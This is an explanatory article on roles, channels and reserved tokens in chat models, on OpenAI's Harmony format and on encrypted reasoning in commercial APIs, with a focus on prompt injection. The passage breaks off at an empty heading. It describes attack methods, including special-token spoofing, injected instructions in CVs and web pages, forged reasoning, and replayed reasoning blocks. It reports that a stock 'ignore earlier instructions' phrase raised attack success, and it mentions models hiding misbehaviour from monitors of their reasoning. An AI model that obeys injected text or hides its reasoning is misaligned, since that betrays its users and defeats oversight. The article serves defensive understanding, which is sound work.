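# Structured response channels in chat models and their vulnerability to prompt injection

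## Roles, channels and special tokens in a chat model's input

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are language models trained to hold conversations and, increasingly, to act as agents that search the web, read email or run programs for a user. Their text comes from several sources. The company behind an application writes instructions, the user types requests, websites and programs return data, and the model produces reasoning and answers. A format divides this text into labelled messages. The labels matter for security because the sources deserve different degrees of trust. If the model treats text from an attacker's web page as a user's request, the attacker can direct what the model does.

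### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer converts text into these numbers. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training a model for conversation does not change this procedure. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

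A chat model's only input is a sequence of tokens, so anything that influences the next token must be in that sequence. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's questions, earlier answers, web pages fetched by a search tool, and the model's own reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token of those steps is added to the sequence before the model computes the next one. Tokens carry no record of their origin. The same word can have the same number in the model's reasoning and on a web page, with only the surrounding tokens to distinguish them.

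OpenAI (2025), in its guide to Harmony, the channel format of its gpt-oss models, uses an example in which a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and the model replies "2 + 2 = 4." A chat window shows the question and the reply. Below is the same exchange as a single stream, with the markers described in words.

| Stretch of the stream | Who produces it |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens a message, the word "user", a marker that ends the header | The serving software |
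| What is 2 + 2? | The person |
| A marker that closes the message, a marker that opens the next one, the word "assistant" | The serving software |
| A channel marker, the word "analysis", a marker that ends the header, a remark that this is simple arithmetic, a closing marker | The model |
| An opening marker, the word "assistant", a channel marker, the word "final", a marker that ends the header, 2 + 2 = 4., a marker that ends the reply | The model |

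"User" and "assistant" are roles, which label who is speaking. "Analysis" and "final" are channels, which label the purpose of each of the model's own messages. The markers are reserved tokens (also called special or control tokens), vocabulary entries that developers keep for message boundaries and headers. The model's chat template is the set of rules that turns a structured conversation into such a stream. As the table shows, the model writes some of the markers itself, including those that separate its reasoning from its answer, and the application relies on them to decide what to display.

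Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One template encloses each user message between a pair of instruction markers, while the other puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. A model learns turn-taking from text in a particular layout, so if the software leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's message, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

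### From typed labels to separate reasoning

Before 2023, developers marked the speakers in a dialogue by hand. An application sent GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, a single block of text, and the developer typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into it. Anyone else whose text went into the block could type the same labels. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) records an early example. Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence inside a text for translation could make GPT-3 abandon the translation, and he then suggested putting the text in quotation marks after a typed label as a defence. Brian Mastenbrook got past this defence with input that seemed to close the quotation and begin a new entry with its own labels.

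OpenAI introduced a standard format, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), together with its chat interface for developers (Willison, *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, 1 March 2023). Developers now sent a list of messages with metadata, which the software still rendered as tokens before the model received it (OpenAI, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*). The new format added special tokens to mark the parts of the prompt. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these tokens, and the prompt began with a system message containing general instructions, followed by the user and assistant messages.

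Chat formats added more labels to support agents. They gained a tool role for content such as search results, which come from neither the user nor the model. Messages could also name a recipient. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant message addressed to a Python interpreter (OpenAI, 2024). Formats then had to mark a reasoning model's chain of thought, the written-out steps that precede its answer. Some templates enclose it in tags, and others, like Harmony, put it in a channel.

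### Who wrote a text, and what it is for

In the arithmetic example, the reasoning and the answer have the same role, assistant, and differ only in their channels. OpenAI describes the channel as "identifying what the intent of the message is". *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), however, counts the chain of thought as a separate role alongside system, user, assistant and tool, because each label also indicates how the model should treat the text. The model should trust its own reasoning and act on it, but it should use the content of a tool result without obeying it.

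It is still useful to distinguish authorship from purpose because an error can affect one without the other. When a model's private reasoning appears in the visible answer, the text has the right author but the wrong purpose. When a model mistakes a sentence on a web page for a user's request, the error is in authorship. A web page that imitates the model's reasoning can cause both errors, since the model treats a stranger's text as its own and as a conclusion it has already reached.

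### Prompt injection

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 for the trick Goodside had demonstrated. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in untrusted text as if they came from someone entitled to give them. The injection is direct when the application's user types it, for instance to make a translation service do something other than translate. It is indirect when a third party plants the text in material the model will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a code file.

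*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and against code-completion engines. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that attackers manipulated their own sessions. With retrieval, the attacker needs no access to the session, and the victim is a user who asked for something harmless. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a simple case in which a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application, and the model does so.

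A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the safety behaviour that developers have trained into a model. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injections, but they need not conflict with anyone's instructions in the conversation.

### Reserved tokens and the comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. To look up a visitor, a carelessly written program puts the visitor's text between quotation marks inside a command. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark and then a command, the database executes that command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command.

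A chat template has the same weakness if the software builds the stream by pasting strings together. A user could type the characters of a closing marker and an opening marker, and the tokenizer would convert them into real special tokens, ending the user's message and starting another under any role the user chose. OpenAI knew of this problem when it designed ChatML. Its documentation, copied to GitHub as *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023), warned that the raw-text version of the format allowed injections "similar to SQL injections".

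Reserved tokens were meant to close this gap. The template inserts the marker's token number directly, while the tokenizer splits the same characters into ordinary tokens when they appear inside a message. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, drew on an explanation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The model's marker for an assistant message is the single token 32001, but the same characters become six ordinary tokens when encoded as plain text. Willison wrote that many programs did not make this distinction. Hugging Face's library had added an option for it in August 2023.

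When the software handles this correctly, no outsider can write a true message boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple and reliable way this gives to tell who wrote any passage, which is to go back to the most recent reserved token and read the role name that follows it. The comparison with databases fails, however, because programmers write the rule a database follows, whereas a model learns its rule from examples. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge who wrote a text by how it sounds instead. David C notes more generally that a language model only predicts the next token and doesn't handle data and instructions separately, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a remedy as complete as the one parameterised queries provide for databases.

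Reserved tokens protect the labels, but they do not determine what a model does with a correctly labelled instruction. In his 2022 article, Willison wished for an interface with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that an OpenAI editing model already had one, but the model still followed instructions in the data field. OpenAI was more hopeful in its ChatML documentation, which described clear labels as an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", since the model could tell where each instruction came from. For that to work, models had to be trained to treat instructions differently depending on their source.

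### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes a ranking of roles that a model learns to apply when instructions conflict. System messages rank highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. For example, a chatbot whose system message makes it a car salesman should switch to Spanish when a user asks, but should not sell a car for one dollar because a user tells it to ignore its instructions.

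For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. They treated every instruction in browsing results as conflicting. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attempts to extract its system message 63% better, and its robustness to jailbreaks, which the training data did not include, rose by more than 30%. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

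Ranking roles by authority has since become standard, with more levels. OpenAI ranks five roles for its gpt-oss models: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The developer message holds what other formats call the system prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that assigns each policy and instruction an authority level. There is less public research on training models to follow such rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a five-level scheme and reports no earlier published recipe with more than three or four levels.

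*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to favour privileged roles even from ordinary training conversations, in which the assistant almost always does what the system message asks, and that deliberate training strengthens this tendency. Any text that acquires a privileged label therefore gains influence. The more faithfully a model applies the role hierarchy, the more an attacker can gain by imitating a more privileged role. Edelman and colleagues call this role spoofing and distinguish it from attacks that try to persuade a model to abandon the hierarchy.

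### How researchers measure attacks

The usual measure of vulnerability to prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. Benchmarks differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 test cases. Each test gives the agent a tool result that already contains the attacker's instruction. The agent fails if it then calls the attacker's tool and, in data-theft cases, also sends the data out. GPT-4, prompted to work as an agent, failed in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions preceded the attacker's request.

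*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates applications for office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking, with 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. The agent must make several tool calls to complete a task, and code then checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether money was transferred. By 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

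Both benchmarks' rates depend on a model's competence as well as its susceptibility to injection. Zhan and colleagues' main figures leave out malformed replies, so a model that often garbles its output is scored only on the remaining cases. In AgentDojo, an agent can look safe because it fails to complete the injected task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that this was because weaker models often accepted the injected task but couldn't carry it out.

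## Harmony, the channel format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and published their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) so that anyone could download and run them. Both use Harmony, the format used in the arithmetic example above. Anyone who runs gpt-oss has to build the model's input and can read all of its output, including the raw reasoning that OpenAI withholds for the models it hosts itself. OpenAI therefore documented the format in unusual detail.

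Developers who use gpt-oss through a hosting service do not need to handle Harmony themselves, because the service converts an ordinary list of messages into it. OpenAI warns developers who write their own conversion that the models "will not work correctly" in any other format.

### Roles, headers and stop tokens

Every Harmony message starts with a header that names a role. The system message has a narrower purpose than in most formats. It lists the model's identity, its training cutoff date, the current date, the reasoning level (low, medium or high), and the available channels and built-in tools. The developer message holds the application's instructions and describes the functions the model may call. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the two are separate because a hosting company may let its customers write developer messages, and it needs a higher-priority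 place for rules that those customers should not be able to override.

In a tool message, the software writes the tool's name in place of the role. The model's reasoning has the role `assistant`, which ranks below `user` and above `tool` among the five roles. An attacker who gets the model to mistake a tool result for its own reasoning therefore raises that text by one rank. Researchers have done this to gpt-oss with forged reasoning.

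A header can also contain a channel, a recipient and a data type. The recipient of a tool call is the function being called, and the recipient of a tool result is the assistant. The model may write the recipient next to the role or next to the channel, so software that reads the output has to accept both positions.

Harmony has seven reserved tokens. Five appear in the arithmetic example: those that open a message, introduce its channel, end its header, close the message and end the reply. The other two are used in tool calls. One introduces the data type in the header, and the model produces the other to request a tool call. The request token and the token that ends the reply are stop tokens, at which the software should stop generating. When the software stores a finished answer for the next turn, it replaces the answer's stop token with the token that closes a message.

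Assistant messages go on one of three channels.

| Channel | What the model puts there | Should the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Reasoning, and most calls to the built-in browser and Python tools | No |
| Commentary | Calls to the developer's functions, and notes that announce a plan before such calls | Only the notes |
| Final | The answer | Yes |

### A question about the weather

OpenAI illustrates tool use with a question about the weather in San Francisco. The developer message describes three functions, one of which returns the current weather for a place. This function takes the place as text and an optional temperature unit, either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

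| Step | Who writes the text | Role and channel |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The user | User, no channel |
| A note that the weather function is needed | The model | Assistant, analysis |
| A function call with the argument "San Francisco" | The model | Assistant, commentary, with the function as recipient |
| The result: sunny, 20 degrees | The weather function; the software adds the header | The function's name, commentary, with the assistant as recipient |
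| The answer | The model | Assistant, final |

After the question, the software adds an opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. It chooses the analysis channel, writes one short sentence of reasoning and closes the message. It then opens a second message on the commentary channel and ends it with the stop token for tool calls. Generation stops there until someone runs the model again.

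The application now reads the recipient and the argument and runs the function to get the weather data. It wraps the data in a tool message and appends this to the conversation. Then it sends the model the whole stream, with a new assistant header at the end. OpenAI's example ends at this header, after which the model would write its answer on the final channel.

In the fourth step, the software wrote the header itself, so the header can be trusted. It copied the content from a weather service without checking it. A function that fetches web pages or e-mails would work the same way, but a stranger could have written the text it returns.

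### Which reasoning the model sees again

The model has no memory between runs apart from the stream, so the software determines which earlier reasoning remains available to it. In an ordinary conversation, the software removes the old reasoning. If the user follows "What is 2 + 2?" with "What about 9 / 2?", the next input contains the first question, the first answer and the new question, but not the model's remark about simple arithmetic.

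Tool calls are an exception, because gpt-oss can call tools in the middle of its reasoning. If the software deleted the reasoning at that point, the model would receive the tool's result without the reasoning that led to the call. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), if the assistant's last message was a tool call, the software keeps all analysis messages since the previous final answer. Once the model has given a new final answer, the software drops those messages, but function calls on the commentary channel can remain.

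In the weather example, the second input contains the model's sentence of reasoning, then the call, then the function's output. An agent that reads twenty web pages before it answers will have twenty results in its input, with its own reasoning between them. Only the headers separate the model's conclusions from what strangers wrote, and the model relies on its earlier reasoning during the same period in which it reads the most untrusted text.

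After the model gives its final answer, its reasoning is removed from the conversation, but tool results may remain. For example, vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve open models, finds the last final answer and removes every earlier message on the analysis channel. It keeps the results of the developer's functions because they are on the commentary channel. If one of these results contains an injected instruction, the model reads the instruction again on the next turn, without any earlier reasoning that recognised it as an attack. OpenAI's rule for removing reasoning serves the model's performance, since gpt-oss expects its input in this form, and was not designed as a defence.

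Because of the exception for tools, the model's reasoning can pass through the developer's program, since many services don't store conversations and the program has to send the history with each request. Kundel (2025) therefore asks hosting companies, in OpenAI's guide *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, to return the raw reasoning to developers, who should pass it back with the tool's output but not display it to end users. When the reasoning comes back, vLLM renders whatever text is in the request's reasoning field as an assistant message on the analysis channel, and the conversion code doesn't check that the model wrote it.

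### A channel is not a level of trust

OpenAI ranks Harmony's roles but not its three channels, so the channel for private reasoning is not defined as more secure than the others.

The commentary channel can hold text from different sources, meant for different readers. In the weather example, it holds both a call that the model wrote and data that an outside service supplied. It can also hold a preamble, which the model may write for the user before a long task. OpenAI's example is a plan to create an HTML file and a JavaScript file and then start a server. The preamble is the model's own text and the user should see it, while a web page that a function returns on the same channel is untrusted and meant for the model.

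OpenAI's model card describes channels as indicating "the intended visibility of each message", but the commentary channel alone doesn't determine whether the user should see a message, so vLLM also checks the recipient. It shows the user a commentary message without a recipient and treats one with a recipient as a tool call. An error in the recipient field can therefore cause vLLM to treat a message meant for the user as a tool call, or to show the user a tool call as an ordinary message.

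Text on the analysis channel is not especially reliable either. OpenAI applied no direct training pressure to the reasoning of gpt-oss, because earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. As a result, the reasoning can contain invented facts and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies. It can also repeat confidential rules from the developer message. OpenAI therefore advises companies to show users a summary, written by a second model that also blocks harmful content.

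A message's header identifies who produced its tokens, but the wording may come from elsewhere. If the model copies a sentence from a web page into its reasoning, the sentence now has the role `assistant` and the channel `analysis`. If it quotes the page in its answer, the sentence enters the next turn as part of a `final` message. In both cases the label is correct, but the copied text now has a higher rank than it had before.

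### What enforces the format

Harmony's rules are enforced in different ways, though they look similar as written. Some depend on the model's training, some on the programs around the model, and some on a grammar that limits which tokens the model can produce.

| Rule | What makes it hold |
|---|---|
| The model follows the developer over the user, and the user over a tool | Training |
| The model reasons on analysis and answers on final | Training; a grammar can enforce the order of headers |
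| A tool result has the tool's name in its header | The renderer, which turns messages into tokens |
| Old reasoning is absent from the next input | The renderer |
| Generation stops after a tool call | Training, which makes the model produce the stop token, and the server, which has to act on it |
| The user doesn't see the reasoning | The parser, which splits the output into messages, and the application |
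| A call's arguments have the right form | Training, or with certainty a grammar |

#### Training

The model learned in training to write its output in the Harmony format, including the headers. The system message lists the valid channels and includes the rule that function calls must go to commentary, but this is an ordinary prompt instruction. OpenAI notes that the model usually calls its built-in tools on analysis and "occasionally" on commentary.

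The same is true of a schema, a description of the form that data must have. A developer can put a schema in the developer message, for example to get a shopping list as structured data. According to OpenAI, this will "only influence the model's behavior" and does not guarantee that the output fits the schema. Kundel offers hosting companies a script that checks whether gpt-oss calls the right tools through their service, and regards a service as probably correct if it produces no invalid requests and scores above 90%. A threshold below 100% is sensible here because the behaviour is learned rather than enforced by a program.

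#### The renderer and the parser

Software can apply Harmony's rules consistently only if its developers have understood them, and in the format's first months OpenAI and others were still correcting their code. In a discussion on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b page at Hugging Face, developers compared the published chat template with the documentation. The template always included old reasoning from before tool calls, even after a final answer. It also treated any text before a tool call as reasoning, so it put preambles meant for the user in the analysis channel. The list of stop tokens in the model's settings also lacked the one for tool calls. One developer reported that the model then kept writing past the call and "kind of goes off the rails". The text after a call should be a tool result, which only the software is supposed to write.

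The documentation also had a mistake, in how it showed earlier answers being closed. The guide used a stop token, so a developer thought the template was wrong to use the ordinary closing token. An OpenAI employee replied that the mistake was in the guide. None of these errors required an attacker, and each changed which text the model saw or the label it appeared under. Kundel warns that a badly formatted prompt can cause "cascading generation issues". If the model's output is parsed incorrectly, pieces of Harmony's markup can appear in the answer the user reads.

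Software also determines a message's rank. A setting in vLLM moves the application's instructions from the developer message to the system message, which raises their rank from second to first without changing their text.

The renderer's most important security function is to keep reserved tokens out of the content. OpenAI's guide places a tool's output between the header and the closing token, but does not specify how to encode output that contains the text of a reserved token. OpenAI recommends its own rendering library, and developers who write their own have to decide how to encode such output.

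#### A grammar during sampling

For a firm guarantee about form, OpenAI tells developers to build a grammar and enforce it while the model generates. The model still computes a probability P(t) for every possible next token t. The grammar then determines the set A of tokens that could continue a valid output, and the software sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest:

P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u), summed over all u in A, for every t in A.

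An invalid token now cannot appear, even if the model gave it a high probability. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo serving software, contrasts this with "hoping the model produces well-formed tool calls". The grammar can force a call to begin and end correctly, make its arguments fit the function's schema and limit the model to one call at a time.

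MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), which describes the tool NVIDIA uses for this, reports that every tool call in its tests had a valid format. In many cases accuracy also improved, because calls no longer failed due to formatting errors. MLC recommends the tool for enforcing format, but not for changing what an output means.

The weather function's schema, for example, permits two temperature units, so a grammar can rule out a third. But the place can be any text, so if an injected instruction led the model to ask about a city other than San Francisco, the grammar would allow the call. Similarly, the schema for a function that sends e-mail could require a correctly formatted address but could not ensure that it was the one the user intended. A stricter schema helps if the developer can list the permitted values in advance, such as a few approved recipients. Otherwise, the model chooses among the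 valid calls, and its choice depends on its training.

### How well gpt-oss follows the ranking

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on conflicts between system, developer and user messages. It then ran several tests comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, one of its proprietary reasoning models at the time.

In the extraction test, the user tries to get the model to reveal the exact text of its system message. In the test OpenAI calls prompt injection hijacking, the user tries to make the model say "access granted", which the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. In the other tests, either the system or the developer message simply forbids the model from saying a certain phrase or revealing a password, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

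| Test | Where the rule stands | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of the system message | System | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Prompt injection hijacking | System | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Forbidden phrase | System | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Forbidden phrase | Developer | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Password | System | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Password | Developer | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

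If the hijacking scores are pass rates, gpt-oss-120b gave in to the user in about 22% of trials, gpt-oss-20b in about 36%, and o4-mini in 8%. All three models did better when the system message banned a phrase without exceptions. A rule with an exception may be harder to defend because the user can pretend to have met the condition, but OpenAI did not test this explanation. gpt-oss-20b also protected a phrase less well when the ban was in the developer message. OpenAI published no sample sizes, so small differences between the scores may be noise.

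OpenAI could not explain why gpt-oss mostly fell short of o4-mini. The two gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini did, so the weakness seems to lie in ranking the roles rather than in refusing harmful requests. OpenAI concluded that developers who write a protective rule into the system message of gpt-oss get less protection than OpenAI gets by doing the same with o4-mini. Developers can train the models further against attacks they encounter.

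All six tests put the hostile text in a user message rather than a tool result, so even the hijacking test does not measure indirect prompt injection. Tool results have the lowest of the five ranks and are the easiest for strangers to reach. The training examples that OpenAI describes likewise involve conflicts between system, developer and user messages. A model that puts its developer above its user might also disregard instructions from a web page, but we can't tell from these scores whether it does.

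Later results from OpenAI indicate that obedience to the ranking of roles can shift in either direction while the format stays the same. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models made by further training gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) repeats the earlier tests. On hijacking, the larger model's score fell from 0.780 to 0.728 and the smaller's from 0.639 to 0.512, but on extraction of the system message the larger model's score rose from 0.832 to 0.993. The models had the same roles and tokens as before, and OpenAI again trained them on conflicts between roles. OpenAI doesn't recommend them for conversation, so the lower scores matter little in practice.

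### Think tags and later open models

Many open models enclose their reasoning in a pair of tags inside the assistant's message and put the answer after the closing tag. NVIDIA lists Qwen3, Step-3 and several of its own Nemotron models among those that use think tags, while Mistral's Magistral uses a bracketed version. The tags separate only reasoning from everything else, so these formats need further markers for tool calls. In Harmony, each piece of reasoning is a separate message with its own header, so the model can alternate between reasoning, tool calls and notes to the user, and the parser can sort them by channel and recipient.

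Tags also make it easy for software to write in the model's place. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how developers can switch off Qwen3's reasoning. The template opens the assistant's message and inserts an empty pair of tags, and the model continues as if it had finished thinking. This use is harmless, but it relies on the model accepting reasoning it did not produce.

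OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard also uses Harmony, but most other later open models that serving software supports have their own formats. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* lists a Harmony parser for gpt-oss and other parsers for DeepSeek V4, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. MLC's *Builtin Structural Tag* has separate grammars for Harmony, Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen.

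Some of these formats nonetheless resemble Harmony. Inkling, another model that vLLM supports, has separate kinds of assistant message for thinking, text and tool calls. It has no text template, and vLLM converts its messages directly to token numbers.

Google's Gemma 4 puts reasoning on a channel called "thought". *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* tells developers to remove old thoughts between ordinary turns but keep them between function calls within a single turn, much as OpenAI does. Gemma's larger models occasionally open a thought channel even when the developer has turned thinking off, another sign that the model's use of channels is learned. The two formats differ most in how they treat tool results. Harmony puts each result in a separate message under the tool's name, whereas Gemma's format puts it inside the model's turn, between a pair of tool-response tokens, so outside data appears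 under the model's role.

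## Signed and encrypted reasoning in commercial interfaces

Companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface (API) face the same problem as those that host gpt-oss. If the interface is stateless, meaning the server keeps no record of the conversation, the model's reasoning passes through the developer's program between tool calls. The program, or anyone who gained access to its stored conversations, could edit the reasoning before it returns to the model or add reasoning the model never produced.

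vLLM accepts whatever text it finds in the reasoning field. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI instead give the developer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the program can store and return but can't read. The server decrypts the copy when it comes back, and the model can then continue from its earlier reasoning. Encryption also lets the companies keep the raw reasoning to themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI show developers at most a summary.

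### What the three companies return and check

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Thought signatures*, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025), and tests that the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026).

| | Anthropic | Google (Gemini 3) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives | A thinking block with a summary or an empty text field, and a signature containing the encrypted reasoning | A thought signature attached to a function call or to the last part of an answer | A reasoning item with an ID and, on request, an encrypted copy of the reasoning |
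| What has to go back | Every thinking block in a turn that uses tools | The signature on the first function call of each step in the current turn | The reasoning item, if the turn includes a function call |
| What the server checks | That Claude generated the block and, on newer models, that nothing before it has changed | That the required signatures are there | That the encrypted data is intact |
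| What happens if the check fails | An error; for a changed context, the developer can have the block dropped instead | An error | An error |

#### Anthropic

A different model writes the summary in a thinking block, and most recent Claude models leave the text field empty unless the developer asks for the summary. The server rebuilds the full reasoning from the signature, so it ignores anything a developer writes into an empty text field before returning the block.

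During tool use, the developer has to return the thinking blocks complete and in their original order. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists separate errors for blocks that differ from what the API returned and for shortened, altered or emptied signatures. Between ordinary turns, the developer may omit old blocks, but not a block between two that are kept.

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, whereas gpt-oss loses its old reasoning after each final answer. Anything that influences a Claude model's reasoning early in a conversation can therefore affect the model much later.

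Some thinking blocks hold text meant for the user. Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls, and each update arrives as a thinking block with its own signature. Harmony puts similar notes on the commentary channel.

#### Google

The version of Google's *Thought signatures* for cloud customers compares the signature to a saved state from which the model resumes its reasoning after a function returns. Gemini 3 requires signatures only for function calls in the current turn, which begins with the user's latest ordinary message. Omitting a signature on plain text causes no error but may lower the quality of later answers.

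Google gives performance as the reason for the strict rule on function calls. It also documents a placeholder value that turns off the validation. Developers need the placeholder when they insert function calls that Gemini did not make, for example after moving a conversation from another model. Google discourages the practice, but because the placeholder exists, a history that Gemini accepts may contain calls it never made.

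#### OpenAI

By default, OpenAI stores the reasoning on its own servers and gives the developer an ID for it, so the text doesn't pass through the developer's program. Some customers' rules forbid OpenAI to retain their data. When these customers send encrypted reasoning back, the server decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it, then encrypts any new reasoning and sends it to them.

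OpenAI presents encrypted items as a way to use reasoning under these retention rules, and does not describe them as a defence against tampering or prompt injection. It recommends returning reasoning around function calls because this improves model performance, by about 3% in its tests on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. OpenAI has since added a response field that lists any reasoning the server withheld from the model.

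### What the encryption establishes

Green examined the encrypted data that Anthropic and OpenAI send to developers. Anthropic calls its version a signature, but Green found no sign of a digital signature, which anyone with the public key could check. Both versions appear to be authenticated encryption, which uses a secret key to hide the data and detect any change to it. The encrypted text was longer when the model reasoned more, and altering it produced an error. Since only the company has the key, developers can't verify the data themselves and have to rely on the company's server.

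An intact block shows that the company's system produced it, but the encryption alone doesn't tie it to a particular conversation or customer. Green returned unmodified blocks out of order, in other conversations and from other accounts, and the servers accepted them. Green inferred that each company probably protected all its customers' reasoning with a single key. Most replayed blocks had no visible effect, but occasionally a model's output showed that the model had used one.

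This matters most for companies that build chat services on these APIs. Green warns that if strangers can insert structured data into the stored conversation, they might add a reasoning block taken from elsewhere. The server would accept the block because it is genuine, even though the model did not produce it in this conversation. Green advised the providers to make blocks unusable outside their original session and account. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the reported behavior. Anthropic saw no security implications in replaying blocks, but said it might change its documentation to warn developers.

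### Anthropic's context check

Anthropic began checking the context of thinking blocks when it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The check requires each block to be returned with the same system prompt, tools and messages that preceded it when the model wrote it. A year earlier, Anthropic had described a block's signature only as a way to verify that Claude had generated the block.

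A thinking block passes only if everything before it in the history, starting with the system prompt and the tools, is unchanged. Suppose an agent reads three e-mails and reasons after each one. If the developer's program later shortens the second e-mail, the reasoning after the first e-mail still passes, but the reasoning after the second and third fails. Adding messages to the end of the history doesn't cause a failure.

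When a block fails, the API rejects the request or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the affected blocks and lets the model answer without them. Anthropic notes that harmless programs can also fail the check, for example by inserting a reminder and later removing it, rebuilding the list of tools, or summarising old turns to save space. It now offers ways to do these things without editing the history. For example, the server can summarise older messages in a signed block, which the developer then sends in their place.

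Anthropic's customer notice *Preserved thinking* gives the main reason for the change as illicit distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output, especially its reasoning, without permission. Anthropic says that people who do this commonly alter earlier turns of a conversation, often using thousands of fake accounts. The resulting models can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Anthropic also says that an unchanged history lets the server reuse cached work, which makes requests faster and cheaper.

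The company introduced the check in stages, starting with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse connected with distillation.

| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Check applies | Check does not apply |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Check applies | Check applies |

Anthropic also restricts which models and accounts can use a block. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. The server drops an unusable block without returning an error. Anthropic says the account rule helps protect private information, since developers sometimes share transcripts and can't see what the encrypted blocks may contain. It says the rule also makes it harder for distillers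 to move collected transcripts to a new account after a ban.

Where both measures apply, they should prevent the replays that Green described, because a block from another conversation would follow a different history. Anthropic does not give prompt injection as a reason for either measure.

### Response prefilling

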